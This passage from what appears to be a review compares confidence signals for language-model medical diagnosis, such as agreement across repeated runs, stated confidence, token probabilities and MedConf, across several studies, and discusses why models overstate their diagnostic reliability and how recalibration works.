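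To turn the counts into a confidence, Testoni and Calixto fitted a regression on 40% of the questions, using whether each answer was correct, and tested it on the other 60%. For DeepSeek, the formula was approximately:

confidence = 0.827 − 0.093 × tokens − 0.020 × questions − 0.084 × "Wait"s

The counts appear to be in standard deviations from their averages, since the constant is close to the model's accuracy. If so, a response one standard deviation above average on all three gets a confidence of 0.63. For s1.1-32B, long traces also lowered confidence, but the weight on "Wait" was positive (+0.071). At a given length, more "Wait"s therefore predicted a correct answer from s1.1-32B and a wrong answer from the other model. *SELFDOUBT* describes trace length as inconsistent across models and instead measures whether explicit checking offsets the doubt a model expresses.

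The regression needed only one run per question but came close to semantic entropy from ten sampled answers on AUROC, ECE and Brier score. It also did better than measures based on the answer's token probabilities. Testoni and Calixto present the comparison in charts without listing the AUROCs, so the exact gap is hard to state. Using only some of the three counts gave worse results, so length alone would not have done as well.

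The regression saves computation, but it needs several hundred questions with known answers, whereas semantic entropy needs none. It also has an advantage in calibration because it learns from questions like those in the test. A plain sum of the three counts, which needs no known answers, still beat the token measures in most comparisons, particularly on AUROC. In less common fields such as occupational therapy and clinical psychology, the method worked well for DeepSeek but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B.

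## Direct comparisons on medical cases

A hospital choosing between confidence signals needs studies that compute several of them for the same model on the same cases. In most such studies, agreement is somewhat better than stated confidence at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. But the difference is often small enough to be due to chance, and in one large benchmark, stated confidence did better on conversations between doctors and patients.

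### GPT-4 on published case records

In the 2023 study by Kotelanski and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement over 11 runs predicted correct diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence and 0.59 for response length. The diagnosis GPT-4 gave most often was correct for 80 of the 191 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (42%).

Doctors can use the accuracy at each level of agreement more easily than the AUROC. When all 11 runs gave the same diagnosis, it was correct nearly 75% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as more runs disagreed, and a diagnosis with only 2 or 3 matching runs was never correct. Kotelanski and colleagues conclude that physicians can trust responses with high or complete agreement and should be sceptical when agreement is low. Their results support scepticism about low agreement better than trust in high agreement, since about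 one in four unanimous diagnoses was wrong.

The 75% accuracy of unanimous diagnoses also depends on how hard the cases were. With 80 correct diagnoses and 111 wrong ones overall, it implies that a correct diagnosis was about four times as likely to be unanimous as a wrong one. If that ratio held elsewhere, a unanimous diagnosis would be right 94% of the time for a model with 80% accuracy, but only 50% of the time for a model with 20% accuracy. The ratio could also change, so a hospital would have to measure it on its own patients.

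Agreement was also too high to use as the probability that a diagnosis was correct. Unanimous diagnoses were correct 75% of the time, and those with 3 matching runs (27% agreement) were never correct. Kotelanski and colleagues did not calculate calibration, but these gaps between agreement and accuracy suggest overconfidence.

Measuring agreement took more computation, with 11 runs compared with one further query for stated confidence. Averaging several confidence ratings might have narrowed the gap. Agreement's lead of 0.06 could also be due to chance, since the paper includes no paired test. Kotelanski and colleagues warn that their results may not apply beyond GPT-4, this set of cases and English text.

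### Four models on free-text questions

In 2024, researchers extended the comparison to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used 200 of the journal's case records, 418 licensing questions without the answer options, and 105 new scenarios modelled on hospital cases. The case records tested only diagnosis, while the other two sets also included treatment questions. Two physicians graded the answers and agreed 93% of the time.

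Each model answered every question 15 times. The researchers measured agreement by having GPT-4 count how many answers matched the most common one, and by using embedding models to measure how similar the answers were on average. The table gives the AUROC of whichever measure did best.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
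| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement beat both stated confidence and token probability in six of these eight comparisons. For Llama 3, stated confidence ranked diagnoses better, but by 0.02 at most. For Llama 2, token probability ranked treatments better. The table slightly overstates how well agreement performed, because picking the best of several measures on the test questions favours those that scored well by chance.

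Three of the four models had a higher AUROC for diagnosis than for treatment. The researchers suggest this is because treatment questions often have several partly correct answers. The mix of questions could also contribute, since GPT-4 got 69% of the licensing questions right but only 32% of the case records. If the diagnosis results pool these sources, as they appear to, a signal can get a higher AUROC just by being lower on case records. The treatment questions included no case records, so this effect would be smaller for treatment.

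Embedding similarity had the highest AUROCs but was badly calibrated, because its values clustered between 0.8 and 1, above every model's accuracy. GPT-4's vote counts had slightly lower AUROCs, from 0.66 to 0.74, but were much closer to the observed accuracy.

A hospital could calibrate the similarity scores using its own cases with known diagnoses. If answers with a similarity of about 0.85 were right 30% of the time, the software would display 30%. Without such cases, the vote count is less misleading to show than the similarity score.

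For GPT-4 and Llama 3, token probabilities were worse than stated confidence at ranking answers. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In a free-text diagnosis, the probability is spread over several tokens and several possible names, which probably explains much of the conflict.

### Ultrasound cases and a combined score

Han and colleagues tested newer models on 94 multiple-choice quizzes from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each quiz gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint or history, along with up to five images. On the median quiz, 59% of the society's subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, chose the right answer. Each model answered every quiz 20 times and included its confidence in each reply.

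The table shows the accuracy of each model's majority answer and the AUROC of four signals. The score in the last column combines agreement with stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated, first run | Stated, average | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 55% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
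| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Agreement was clearly better than the first stated confidence only for Gemini, where its 95% interval was 0.682 to 0.897, compared with 0.439 to 0.625 for stated confidence. For each of the other three models, the two intervals overlapped heavily. Han and colleagues calculated the intervals with DeLong's method but did not report the paired test that the method also provides.

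The combined score was the best signal for every model except Claude, whose best signal was the confidence it stated on the first run. Averaging Claude's ratings over repeated runs lowered the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.636, which is surprising because averaging normally removes noise. Han and colleagues suspect that the higher value was luck. The two AUROCs were also computed on different answers. The first used Claude's first answer, which was right 49% of the time, and the second used its majority answer, which was right 55% of the time.

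To compute the combined score, the researcher multiplies the vote share of each answer by the average confidence the model stated when giving it:

score(*a*) = (*n*ₐ / *K*) × *c*ₐ

where *n*ₐ is the number of runs that chose answer *a*, *K* is the total number of runs and *c*ₐ is the average stated confidence for that answer. The highest score supplies both the answer and the signal. In an example from the paper, 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, and 8 choose B with 90%. A scores 12/20 × 80 = 48 and B scores 8/20 × 90 = 36, so the answer is A with a signal of 48.

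The highest-scoring diagnosis can differ from the majority choice. If 11 runs chose A with 60% confidence and 9 chose B with 95%, A would score 33 and B about 43. That should be rare, because models tend to state similar percentages for everything. More often, the stated confidence distinguishes cases with equal agreement. If the runs are unanimous for two patients, but the model states 95% confidence for one and 80% for the other, the first gets a higher score.

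Multiplying agreement by average stated confidence also improved calibration. GPT-5's ECE was 0.098 for the combined score, compared with 0.206 for agreement alone and 0.172 for average stated confidence alone. As with entropy, part of the reason may be that the score is lower. For example, an agreement of 90% and a stated confidence of 85% give 76.5%. If the stated confidence were already accurate, multiplying it by agreement would make it too low.

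The evidence that the combined score ranks answers better than agreement alone is weak. For Gemini, the difference in AUROC was 0.036. Even if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.024, so the difference could be due to chance. Han and colleagues also devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases. They call for validation on other datasets.

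They emphasise that only the combined score reached statistical significance for GPT-4o. But the combined score's *P* value was 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the first stated confidence, and the table alone contains 16 significance tests. A more cautious reading is that no signal worked well for GPT-4o on these images.

### Specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto criticise earlier medical comparisons for using outdated models and reporting only overall results. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. Each model wrote a long answer that ended in an option letter. The researchers measured semantic entropy by sampling ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time, and calculating the entropy of the chosen options.

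Semantic entropy was the strongest signal overall on both discrimination and calibration. It worked well even for small models, whereas stated confidence was more reliable in larger ones. Token probabilities did poorly, but the method put them at a disadvantage. Testoni and Calixto computed them over the whole long answer, which mixed the probability of the chosen letter with those of many words that had little to do with the choice.

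The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC for semantic entropy, significantly above the second-best model (*p* = 0.03). It was also among the least accurate and worst calibrated. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, in which smaller models made more errors that varied between runs, and voting reveals such errors.

A high AUROC is therefore a poor reason to choose a model. Llama-3.2-3B answered 54% of the diagnosis questions correctly, and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, answered 85% correctly. Suppose the smaller model's confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.80 and was normally distributed for both correct and incorrect diagnoses. If a doctor accepted only the more confident half of its diagnoses, about 76% of those would be correct. If the doctor instead accepted every diagnosis from the larger model, about 85% would be correct, and there would be no rejected diagnoses to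 check.

A more accurate model could also be worse calibrated. On paediatric questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. On questions about procedures and operations, the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate, at 72%, but its confidence was the worst on both measures, which a hospital could not have predicted from the model's overall results.

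Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of a number. The program samples 20 responses and keeps enough options that the set should contain the correct one for 90% of questions. A doctor would see one diagnosis for a clear case and two or three for a doubtful one. On diagnosis questions from six common specialties, the results were as follows:

| Model | Sets containing the correct answer | Average number of options |
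|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 95.3% | 1.19 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 89.7% | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 1.09 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target because its sets were too small. When the model was wrong, the correct answer had often appeared in too few of the 20 samples for the program to add it to the set. The method relies on the same votes as agreement, so it also fails to detect consistent errors.

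### A psychiatry exam

Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer 150 five-option exam questions ten times each. They graded the first answer and measured consistency by the variance of the five vote shares. The variance is 0.2 when every run chooses the same option and 0 when the votes split evenly.

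Consistency correlated with correctness at 0.68 for GPT-4, 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for GPT-3.5. Stated confidence had no detectable correlation with correctness for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5, the results show a weak positive correlation of 0.21, but the abstract calls the relationship negative. The average confidence was 72.8 for right answers and 70.9 for wrong ones, which fits the positive correlation.

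The paper gives no AUROCs, but they can be estimated from its counts. GPT-4 gave the same answer on all ten runs for 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. A signal that recorded only whether the vote was unanimous would have an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.83. GPT-4 got only 24 questions wrong, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.73 to 0.92. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.78. About 95% of each model's unanimous answers were right, compared with 75% for GPT-4 on the journal's case records. The difference is mainly because the exam was easier.

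These results are hard to compare with others because, in every run after the first, Hanss and colleagues showed the model a list of its previous answers to the question. They did this to provoke inconsistency within a small number of runs, but it meant that the runs were not independent. A model might repeat an answer because it is on the list, or change it because being asked again suggests the answer was wrong.

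Hanss and colleagues also asked for the model's confidence before it had answered, as the likelihood that it could produce an accurate and relevant response. The model was therefore rating its ability to answer the question, not the correctness of a particular answer. GPT-4 gave ratings below 20 for 65% of the questions it went on to answer correctly, which suggests that it did not interpret the scale as intended. They acknowledge that asking after the answer might have worked better. Their results are good evidence against this prompt, but not against stated confidence in general.

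### Consultations with part of the information

In all these comparisons, the model received the whole case at once. Ren and colleagues instead revealed each case in six stages: a single exchange or sentence (labelled 1%), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of the text. The model gave a free-text diagnosis at every stage. The cases were 171 simulated consultations from DDXPlus, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD, and 181 MedQA cases without answer options.

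The team compared 27 methods on Llama-3.1 and also tested those that needed only text on GPT-4.1. The table gives the AUROC of the leading method in each category, as listed in the paper, and of MedConf, the team's new method.

| Model and cases | Token probability | Repeated answers | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
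| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.690 |

Stated confidence did better than the methods that use repeated answers on both sets of conversations, for both models, but worse on MedQA. On the conversations, the gaps for Llama-3.1 were 0.018 and 0.008. With 171 cases split evenly between right and wrong, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, so these two results are practically ties. The gaps for GPT-4.1, 0.060 and 0.035, are more suggestive of a real difference.

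The "repeated answers" column also includes methods that measure something other than agreement. On the conversations, the leading method was embedding similarity. For Llama-3.1 on MedQA, it was the length-adjusted average token probability of the sampled answers, which does not measure whether the answers match. Kotelanski and colleagues instead counted votes over diagnoses grouped by hand, so the table does not compare stated confidence with their measure.

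#### What the six stages do to the scores

Ren and colleagues do not say whether they calculated AUROC separately at each stage or pooled the stages. Pooling stages distorts AUROC in the same way as pooling easy and hard datasets. If a model diagnosed 20 of 100 patients correctly after one exchange and 60 after the full conversation, a signal that recorded only the stage would have a pooled AUROC of 0.71, higher than most values in the table.

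Pooling would probably favour stated confidence over agreement. A model that has read only one exchange can lower its confidence rating because it has little information, while its repeated answers may all name the same common disease. Recognising a lack of information helps a program decide whether to ask another question, but it is less useful to a doctor choosing which completed cases to check.

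Ren and colleagues correlated average confidence with average accuracy over the six stages. For GPT-4.1, the simplest form of stated confidence had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all three datasets, while the vote share had correlations of 0.11 on DDXPlus, 0.36 on MediTOD and 0.83 on MedQA. These results are not decisive because each correlation is based on only six points and has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

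Even a correlation near 1 is little evidence that a signal can identify which patients were misdiagnosed. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the model received more of the case, so the percentage of the text revealed would also correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. But that percentage can't be used to tell which of two fully described patients has the wrong diagnosis, because it would be 100% for both. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since a model could be 40 percentage points too confident at every stage and still have a correlation of 1.

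When the team added paraphrases of what the patient had already said, Llama-3.1's stated confidence for the same case varied by 48% of its mean, about twice as much as its agreement. Stated confidence may therefore change with the amount of text, even when the added text contains no new information.

#### Checking the diagnosis against its criteria

MedConf is a more elaborate way of obtaining a stated confidence. The model first makes a diagnosis. The program then retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical sources, and the model turns them into a list of criteria, rating each as strong, moderate or weak. The model marks each criterion as supported by the patient's account, contradicted by it or missing from it, then states a confidence from 0 to 100 based on the list.

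The paper's example is the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, whom the model diagnoses with appendicitis in 10 of 15 runs. The average token probability is 0.76, and the model gives a confidence of 60 after explaining its reasoning. MedConf lists eight criteria. Nausea and fever are supported, but the other six are missing, including pain in the lower right of the abdomen, a raised white blood cell count and a scan. The model then gives a confidence of 30.

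MedConf had the highest AUROC in every row of the table, exceeding the best alternative by 0.05 on average. The size of this lead is uncertain, partly because the paper lists MedConf's AUROC for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus as 0.722 in one table and 0.772 in another. MedConf also had access to medical references that the other methods lacked. Without retrieval, its AUROC on those cases was 0.670, the same as for ordinary stated confidence.

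Ren and colleagues then used each signal to measure a program's confidence as it questioned a simulated patient. The program stopped and made its diagnosis once confidence passed a threshold.

| Signal | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability was high from the start, so the program stopped too early. But conversation length depends on the threshold as well as the signal, and a higher threshold for token probability would have produced longer conversations and perhaps more correct diagnoses. MedConf's advantage over agreement is easier to interpret because conversations using those two signals were almost equally long.

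### Patients in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with 100 adult patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each chart and settled on a final diagnosis.

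Of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, 88 (90%) had a final diagnosis that matched or came very close to one on AMIE's list of up to seven candidates. The first candidate matched for 55 patients (56%). AMIE kept a working list of diagnoses during the conversation, and the researchers had another Gemini model extract the probability of each candidate after every turn.

AMIE's uncertainty fell during the conversation by a similar amount whether or not its final list of diagnoses was correct, so a doctor could not have used that fall to tell which lists were wrong. The six-stage correlations have a similar weakness, because confidence can rise with the amount of information in every conversation without rising more in those that end in the right diagnosis.

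The study is too small to establish that the signal has no value. Only 10 of the 98 lists omitted the final diagnosis. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.85. It would be easier to test whether a signal predicts that the first candidate is correct, because that candidate was wrong for 43 patients.

The final diagnoses were also less certain than exam answers. Tests confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients, but it was presumptive for the other 52, often because the symptoms went away without further investigation. The primary care provider had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so a wrong but persuasive suggestion could have influenced the diagnosis in the chart and then been counted as correct.

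### Why the order of the signals changes

These studies differ in too many ways to show why their AUROCs differ. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Ren and colleagues used the same models and methods on all three datasets, yet the ranking of stated confidence and repeated answers changed between the conversations and MedQA. The type of case therefore seems to matter, although the gaps are small and the change could be due to chance.

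Missing information alone cannot explain that change, because the team also revealed the MedQA cases in stages. One possible explanation is the choice of diseases. DDXPlus contains only 49 diseases, many with overlapping symptoms, so a model may give the same common diagnosis in every run. MedQA cases cover more of medicine and often depend on a specific detail, which a model might use in only some runs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

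Which signal is better also depends on the model. On the same 94 ultrasound quizzes, agreement was a far better signal than first stated confidence for Gemini, but a slightly worse one for Claude. Eryılmaz and colleagues found that agreement helps detect errors only when they vary between runs rather than recur, and models differ in which kind they make. Temperature is a less likely cause of the difference, since AUROC did not change between settings of 0.5 and 1 in the 2024 comparison of four models.

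The way researchers ask for confidence could explain much of the remaining differences between studies. Hanss and colleagues asked before the model answered and found almost no relationship between confidence and correctness. Han and colleagues asked for confidence and the diagnosis in the same reply, and Kotelanski and colleagues asked in a separate query that included only the case and the diagnosis. No medical study has compared all three methods on the same cases, so a poor result for stated confidence may be due as much to how researchers asked as to the model.

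Grading standards also differ. Each exam question has one correct letter, the physicians who graded the journal's cases required a diagnosis as specific as the published one, and the clinic's reviewers accepted a close match anywhere on a list of diagnoses. If a model answers "pneumonia" on every run for a patient with bacterial pneumonia, that unanimous answer is wrong by the journal graders' standard but correct by the clinic reviewers' standard.

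## Why models overstate their diagnostic reliability

On the journal's 191 case records, GPT-4 stated an average confidence of 69%, but only 80 of its diagnoses (42%) were correct. Researchers have proposed several causes for this kind of gap, and more than one may affect the same model.

### The same "90" on easy and hard cases

Part of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from the cases rather than the model. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every diagnosis. The table compares that figure with three accuracy levels that GPT-4o or GPT-4 reached in earlier studies.

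| Cases | Accuracy | Overstatement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions with options | 89% | 1 point | 0.10 |
| Licensing questions without options | 76% | 14 points | 0.20 |
| Journal case records | 42% | 48 points | 0.47 |

The model looks almost perfectly calibrated in the first row and badly overconfident in the last, although it behaves the same way in both and its AUROC is 0.5 in every row.

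Real models come close to this. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on difficult questions from two medical datasets. The model's average confidence was 90% on both, but it answered 54% of the MedQA questions and 43% of the MedMCQA questions correctly. Outside medicine, *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B got 43% of a set of reasoning puzzles right and 10% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Its ECE was 0.47 on the puzzles and 0.75 on the mathematics problems. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, those figures imply that its average confidence fell only from 90% to 85%.

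Difficulty also depends on the model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the probabilities two models assigned to their chosen answers on the same licensing questions. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its probability averaged 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Good calibration on an exam is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the cases doctors find hard, which are the ones they are most likely to ask a model about. Difficulty explains why the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies in size, but not why stated confidence starts so high or falls so little as cases get harder.

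### Numbers copied from human writing

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate how people write about confidence. People often write that they are 90% or 95% sure but seldom that they are 37% sure, so a model trained on their text would learn to write the same numbers. Those numbers described the writers' own knowledge, and nothing in the text links them to how often the model is right.

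The clustering of ratings on multiples of five fits this idea, but other causes could produce high ratings. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with chatbots on factual questions that nobody could look up. The people and most of the models were overconfident, but all the models except ChatGPT were better calibrated than the people, so those models were not simply reproducing human overconfidence.

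Imitation also doesn't easily explain why models that learned from much the same public text behave so differently. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology reports to patients and rated their own confidence out of ten. The share of safety-critical errors with a rating of at least 8 was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok. Imitating written percentages also can't explain overconfident token probabilities, because the model never writes those. A direct test would compare the numbers in a model's training text with the numbers it states, but the medical studies have measured only the stated numbers.

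### Training on people's preferences

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that get a high reward.

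Pretraining directly penalises overconfident token probabilities, because the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 0.1 to the alternative, its average loss is 0.76. Changing those probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 cuts the loss to 0.61. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this argument to explain why pretrained models tend to be well calibrated. RLHF has no such penalty, and a reader may well prefer an answer that sounds sure.

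The best-known evidence that post-training worsens calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The two nearly matched before post-training, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards. *DiCal* (2026) found the same change between Llama-3.1-8B and several post-trained versions of it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF from the rest of post-training, and both concern token probabilities on a general exam, not stated confidence in a diagnosis.

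Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by making two copies of an answer and adding a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. Since the copies differed only in stated confidence, nothing else could explain the preference.

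Before preference training with such rewards, two open models spread their confidence ratings across a scale from 0 to 10. Afterwards, most of their ratings were near the top. Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Using it reduced calibration error. On one set of arithmetic problems, expected calibration error fell by 6.4 percentage points and accuracy rose by 2.7. Biased rewards are therefore a cause of overconfidence, at least in these models.

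Preference training cannot be the only cause. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, it was right 40% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.53, which implies an average confidence of about 93%. A pretrained model can therefore have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write percentages that are far too high. Preference training may even harm the written percentages less than the token probabilities. Martinez cites a study by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

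### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' overconfidence to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, however small the chance of success. A diagnosis with a 42% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.42 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way.

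One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so a diagnosis with a 42% chance of being correct would lose 4.8 points on average (0.42 − 0.58 × 9 = −4.8), and the model should decline to answer. Some human exams, including India's NEET, have deducted points for wrong answers.

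This argument explains why a model names a disease instead of declining to answer, but not why it states 69% confidence. The usual scoring ignores the stated confidence, so a model could guess, report an accurate 42%, and lose no points. The argument is also mathematical, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different scoring rules.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on whether each answer was correct. Accuracy on the multi-paragraph questions rose from 40% to 63%, and the ECE fell to 0.37. At 63% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 implies that the model was stating almost 100% confidence for every answer, so the lower ECE is not good evidence of better calibration. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning that its stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. On six other tests, where accuracy barely changed,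 the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. It remains unclear why stated confidence rose to nearly 100%, since the reward did not depend on confidence.

Training for correctness does not always have this effect. Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models derived from it. On the mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.24 after training on another model's chains of thought, and to 0.18 in the model that also had reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.93. The reasoning models wrote long chains of thought, which may give a model more chances to lower its confidence.

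The same reasoning training almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. On two sets of factual questions, the 14-billion-parameter model declined to answer 1,136 times before this training and about 100 times afterwards, with no gain in accuracy. Nearly all of the drop came when the model was trained on another model's chains of thought, before its own reinforcement learning. Training on another model's reasoning can therefore make a model guess more, even when developers don't directly reward guessing.

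### Rating an answer it has already written

A model usually states its confidence after its diagnosis, and often after an argument for that diagnosis. It generates the number as a continuation of that text, and a high number is a natural continuation of a page of reasons for botulism. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, most models were worse calibrated when they rated their confidence after answering than before, while people were better calibrated. Claude Sonnet, for example, went from underconfident to overconfident.

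The study by Martinez offers some medical evidence. The model wrote a diagnosis with its reasoning, then turned the reasoning into four factual questions. It answered them once without the reasoning in the prompt and once with it. Martinez then lowered the model's confidence in proportion to the share of answers that differed. On MedQA, average confidence fell from 90% to 42%, so about half the answers must have changed when the model could see its reasoning. That share is probably too high, because the program compared wording and could count two phrasings of the same fact as different.

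Two results limit how much of the overconfidence this can explain. Kotelanski and colleagues showed GPT-4 its diagnosis but not its reasoning, and the model was still overconfident by 27 points. Boie and colleagues had their models explain each answer before rating it, yet GPT-5's ECE was only 0.063. However, GPT-5 was 91% accurate, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 9 points.

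*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites work by Seo and colleagues that suggests almost the opposite explanation, that models are overconfident because their ratings depend too little on the answer. To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could show GPT-4 the newborn's case with the diagnosis of Pompe disease, then with botulism, then with something absurd such as a broken wrist. If the rating hardly changed, the answer would have little influence on it, which would support Seo and colleagues' explanation.

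A model's stated confidence can leave out information that the model has. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on trivia questions. The model gave nearly the maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, and its ratings separated correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.554, where 0.5 is chance). A simple classifier that read the model's internal values reached 0.805 on the same questions.

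### Missing information about the patient

A diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said and still be premature. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented consultation. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 and recommends immediate surgery. When the patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, the model switches to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. In the better version, the model asks about diarrhoea first and gives a confidence of 60. It reaches 90 only after being told that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch, which points to gastroenteritis.

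*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise when real hospital notes lack the evidence to confirm a diagnosis. About half of the notes lacked evidence that the formal diagnostic criteria require. For example, a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath may have had a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a temporary weakening of the heart, and a doctor cannot be sure which without an image of the coronary arteries. Four open models with 70 billion parameters scored at most 0.057 for recognising this uncertainty. After training on notes annotated with the diagnostic criteria, they scored between 0.59 and 0.66.

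The 0.057 figure understates the untrained models' performance. On published case reports, such models averaged 0.40, and five large commercial models averaged 0.52. The trained models scored 0.80 to 0.90 on those reports but averaged only 0.47 on notes about diseases absent from their training, so part of what they learned was specific to the diseases they had seen.

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about metacognition, the broader ability to judge one's own knowledge. Although models reach expert-level accuracy on medical exams, they found significant gaps in the models' ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, adjust their confidence and identify questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026)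 reanalyses the same benchmark with GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5 and argues in response that these abilities may be separate. A model might rank its answers well and still fail to notice that the correct option is missing.

Incomplete information probably explains little of GPT-4's 27-point gap, because the case records are long and detailed. The diagnosis prompt also told GPT-4 to assume that the text covered all the relevant details from figures and tables, which meant overlooking any that were missing. The later confidence prompt did not repeat this instruction. Incomplete information should matter more in a clinic, where a conversation starts with one complaint.

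### Recalibrating on known cases

The most direct remedy corrects the model's confidence without addressing why it is too high. A hospital collects cases with known diagnoses, measures how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and displays that accuracy instead of the model's confidence. A related method, temperature scaling, divides the model's token scores by a constant chosen to fit such cases.

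In its crudest form, recalibration would subtract 27 points from everything GPT-4 stated about the case records:

| | Average when right | Average when wrong | Overall average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 79% | 64% | 69% | 0.71 |
| Minus 27 points | 52% | 37% | 42% | 0.71 |

The average confidence now matches the accuracy, but the diagnoses are still ranked by confidence in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. Removing overstatement therefore does not necessarily help anyone tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. A doctor with time to check 50 patients would check the same 50 as before and find the same mistakes.

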